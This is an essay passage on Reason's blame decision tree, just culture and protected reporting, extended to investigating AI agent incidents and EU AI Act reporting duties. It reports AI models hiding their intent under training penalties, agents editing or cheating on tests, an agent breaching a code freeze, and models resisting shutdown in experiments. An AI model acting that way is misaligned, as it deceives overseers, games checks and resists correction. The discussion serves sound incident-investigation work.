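To decide whether someone deserves blame, Reason proposes a decision tree. An investigator applies it separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident:

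1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it was sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, the person is highly culpable, though less so if the drug was for a medical condition.
3. Did the person knowingly violate safe procedures? If so, the investigator asks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were, the violation was possibly reckless. If not, the system induced it.
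4. Would a comparable person have done the same? If not, the investigator looks for deficiencies in training, selection or experience. If there were any, the system induced the error. Otherwise the error was possibly negligent.
5. If a comparable person would have done the same, does this person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests that training or counselling may help.

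The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. The investigator asks whether someone with similar qualifications and experience, in the person's place, would have acted differently given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blame only hides problems in the system. Reason also suggests asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they would not have done the same.

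One of Reason's cases is the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the 1988 rail disaster at Clapham Junction in London. The technician did not intend a crash, and nothing in Reason's account suggests drugs or a knowing violation, so the substitution test applies. The technician fails it, because a properly trained technician would probably have done the wiring differently. But this technician was hard-working and largely self-taught, and had picked up bad practices without adequate training or supervision. The tree therefore classifies the act as a largely blameless, system-induced error. Dismissing the technician would not have fixed the railway's poor training.

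The hurried technician's case would exit the decision tree at the third question. If the checklist was sound and the technician had enough time to complete it, skipping a step was a possible reckless violation. If managers routinely scheduled more checks than anyone could finish, it was closer to a system-induced violation.

The tree is used to grade blame, not to explain accidents. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 approaching Nairobi misheard "seven five zero zero" as "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The crew saw the ground just in time. The co-pilot had been taking an unauthorised tapeworm medicine that could cause drowsiness. Reason classes this as substance abuse with mitigation. But an alert pilot can also mishear a number, so the airline would still have had grounds to improve how crews check altitudes.

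Reason estimates, from experience rather than a count, that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. Other organisations have similar procedures. Network Rail's *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart*, for example, sets out four tests in order: deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history.

### Just culture and protected reports

Reason intended his tree to support a "just culture", in which people can report ordinary errors without fear but know which conduct is unacceptable. He rejects a blanket amnesty because workers often know who the habitual rule-breakers are, and lose confidence in a system that never disciplines them.

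The engineer David Marx developed a simpler approach with three classes: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. Behaviour is at-risk if the person does not recognise the risk or wrongly believes it is justified, and reckless if the person consciously disregards a serious, unjustifiable risk. According to a chart from the University of Maryland Medical System (2020), managers should console the person after a human error, coach them after at-risk behaviour, and consider corrective action after reckless behaviour. In all three cases, they should also check for a system failure.

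This approach divides violations by what the person understood. The hurried technician's behaviour was at-risk if the step seemed pointless, and reckless if the technician knew the step might prevent a serious fault. By contrast, under the European aviation definition on SKYbrary, a just culture does not tolerate "wilful violations". Taken literally, that includes the shunters' violations, which Reason's tree would probably treat more leniently because the rule was unworkable.

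The US Aviation Safety Reporting System gives the distinction legal consequences. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to send their reports to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. Under an older edition of the rules that Reason quotes, the FAA could still find that a pilot had broken a regulation, but would not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

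- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot had sent NASA a report within ten days.

The FAA uses "violation" for any breach of its regulations, including an accidental one. The first condition therefore separates cases in much the same way as Reason's distinction between errors and violations.

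The system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 during 1995. But a pilot who broke a bad rule on purpose has less protection than one who forgot a good rule, even though the first pilot may know more about what needs changing. Because deliberate acts get less protection, pilots also have a reason to describe them as accidental or not report them, so the database probably understates deliberate violations.

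### Judging an act after the outcome

Dekker (2008) argues in *Just culture* that people assign culpability after an act, rather than it being a property of the act, and that another description of the same event may lead to a different remedy. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel have likewise criticised "human error" as a judgement that people make in hindsight.

Dekker doubts that the questions in Reason's tree can settle where the line lies, because each one requires a further judgement about what counts as intent, how to prove it, or whether a company's training was deficient. Even the word "violation" implies that the worker was wrong and the rule was right. But workers often have to adapt written procedures to the conditions they face, and the procedure that would have worked is much easier to identify once the outcome is known.

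Dekker's main example is a British surgeon who moved to New Zealand and was charged with manslaughter after three patients died. The deaths could also be treated as a problem with how the country integrates foreign doctors, how often surgeons have to prove their skills, or how the hospital staffed its operations, none of which a prosecution would fix. The surgeon testified that there were no regular junior staff to help, only medical students.

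Threats of prosecution can also make accidents harder to learn from. Dekker argues that such threats deter people from reporting errors more than from making them, and cites a 50 per cent drop in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss.

The usual reply is that an organisation still has to decide whether someone should keep their job, and that refusing to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct leaves the decision to managers' discretion. Dekker does not deny that such judgements are possible, but he prefers a forward-looking kind of accountability, in which people work out what needs to change and who is responsible for changing it. He also thinks that who draws the line matters more than where it lies. Reason's use of peers partly addresses that concern, but hindsight can bias peers too. They might judge more fairly if they saw the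 facts before learning the outcome.

### Repairing an AI system

A penalty deters people partly because they can anticipate it and want to avoid it. Fining or dismissing an AI system makes no obvious sense, but developers can penalise the conduct in training, which changes the model directly. This can have a drawback similar to the one Dekker describes. For example, OpenAI's penalties for "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent.

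Some other purposes of punishment apply more easily to AI. Reason argues that dismissing a reckless worker protects colleagues, and withdrawing a model or its permissions can similarly protect users. Penalties can still deter the companies that build and use AI systems. Investigators should still examine those companies after calling an agent's act deliberate, because they can also apply the tree to the developer who gave the agent its permissions.

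The label is most useful for choosing a repair:

| What the investigation finds | Possible remedy for a person | Possible repair for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the rule | Checklists, reminders, fewer interruptions | Keep the rule in the text that the model processes, and repeat it before risky actions |
| Misunderstood the task or lacked knowledge | Training, better manuals | Clearer instructions, missing information, a more capable model |
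| Knowingly departed from the rule | Changes to rules, incentives or supervision | Changes to training rewards, permissions or monitoring |
| Aimed to cause harm | Removal, prosecution | Withdraw the system, and investigate its training and anyone who directed it |

A strict limit on permissions can work whatever the cause of a failure. Replit separated its development and production databases, which should help whether its agent had forgotten the code freeze or disregarded it. But an agent whose job includes writing tests needs permission to change test files, so the wrong label could lead its developer to choose the wrong fix. If the agent cheats on purpose, switching to a more capable model might only make it better at cheating.

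Trying a repair also gives evidence about the cause, but doesn't prove it. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini complied every time once the instructions stated the priorities clearly. That was a good reason to improve the instructions, whether or not Gemini had misunderstood the original ones.

Reason's question about whether procedures were workable also applies to agents. If a developer tells an agent to make every test pass, forbids changes to the tests and does not let it report failure, the agent cannot comply when a test is faulty. Fixing those instructions would work better than retraining the agent.

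### A substitution test for AI

The substitution test has two possible forms for AI. Investigators could give other models the same task, which is closest to Johnston's version, or run the same model many times. The two forms are more informative together. Suppose an agent has edited a failing test:

| | Other models often edit the test | Other models rarely edit it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model often edits it | Check the task, instructions and permissions, as well as flaws that the models may share | Check this model's training and settings |
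| The same model rarely edits it | Check why the task provokes the behaviour in other models | Look for something unusual in the original run, and limit the damage from rare failures |

Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If an agent edits the test in 1 per cent of runs, the probability of seeing no edits in *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for 100 runs and 5 per cent for 300. Investigators should exclude the original incident when they estimate the rate, since they chose it because it went wrong.

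Johnston's test depends on how events looked at the time, so the replay has to reproduce the agent's input at that point, including the text of a long session if there was one. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model version, the random seeds and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's outputs vary. Reusing the seeds helps to reconstruct the original run, but investigators need different seeds to estimate how often the behaviour recurs. They may also need the scaffolding code and the state of the agent's tools.

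A passed test means less for AI than for people, because models from different companies may share training methods and data, and so share a flaw. The leading models of 2025 cheated frequently on ImpossibleBench, which suggests that the "system" to investigate includes how the whole industry trains its models. The fact that cheating was common does not make it acceptable or show that the task alone caused it.

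The results also depend on the set-up. When instructed to allow shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in Palisade's experiment but not in Google DeepMind's, which measured compliance more strictly. A company that chose its own replay could make its model look better or worse than other companies' models.

The substitution test also doesn't separate errors from violations, because a deliberate shortcut can be common too. In Reason's tree, a separate question about knowing violations comes before it. If every model edits the tests in a coding task, the investigator still has to find out whether the edits were knowing violations.

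### What EU law asks about causes

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, requires reporting when an incident or malfunction of a high-risk AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. *How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary of draft guidance by the law firm OlarteMoure, lists death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Article 73 does not mention intent, so an accident and a deliberate shortcut can both be reportable.

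The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

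The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before doing any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This rule could help preserve the version of the system that investigators need for a substitution test.

Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, have a separate duty. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the information signatories must report includes the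 chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. They have between two and 15 days to report, depending on severity, and must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The summary does not list intent among the required details. In a 2025 discussion of a draft of the Code, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to carry out a root cause analysis. Without guidance, one company might stop at "user error" while another traces the same incident to its own training and permissions.

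The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives accountability and early detection of risks as aims of Article 73. Dekker's argument suggests that these aims can conflict, because companies may be less candid if a report can be used against them. According to act legal, the Commission states that a report about a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is weaker than the US aviation rule, which removes specific penalties.

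The dates have changed. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, although it left Article 73's own start date of 2 August 2026 in place. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives the date for general-purpose models:

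| Incident reporting duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

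Intent matters more in the Act's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The 2026 regulation introduced the ban, which applies from 2 December 2026. The ban covers providers whose systems are intended to make such material, and providers whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly do so without adequate safeguards. Organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it for that purpose. If an organisation generates such an image by accident, the provider could therefore be in breach for failing to prevent a foreseeable result, but the organisation would not be.
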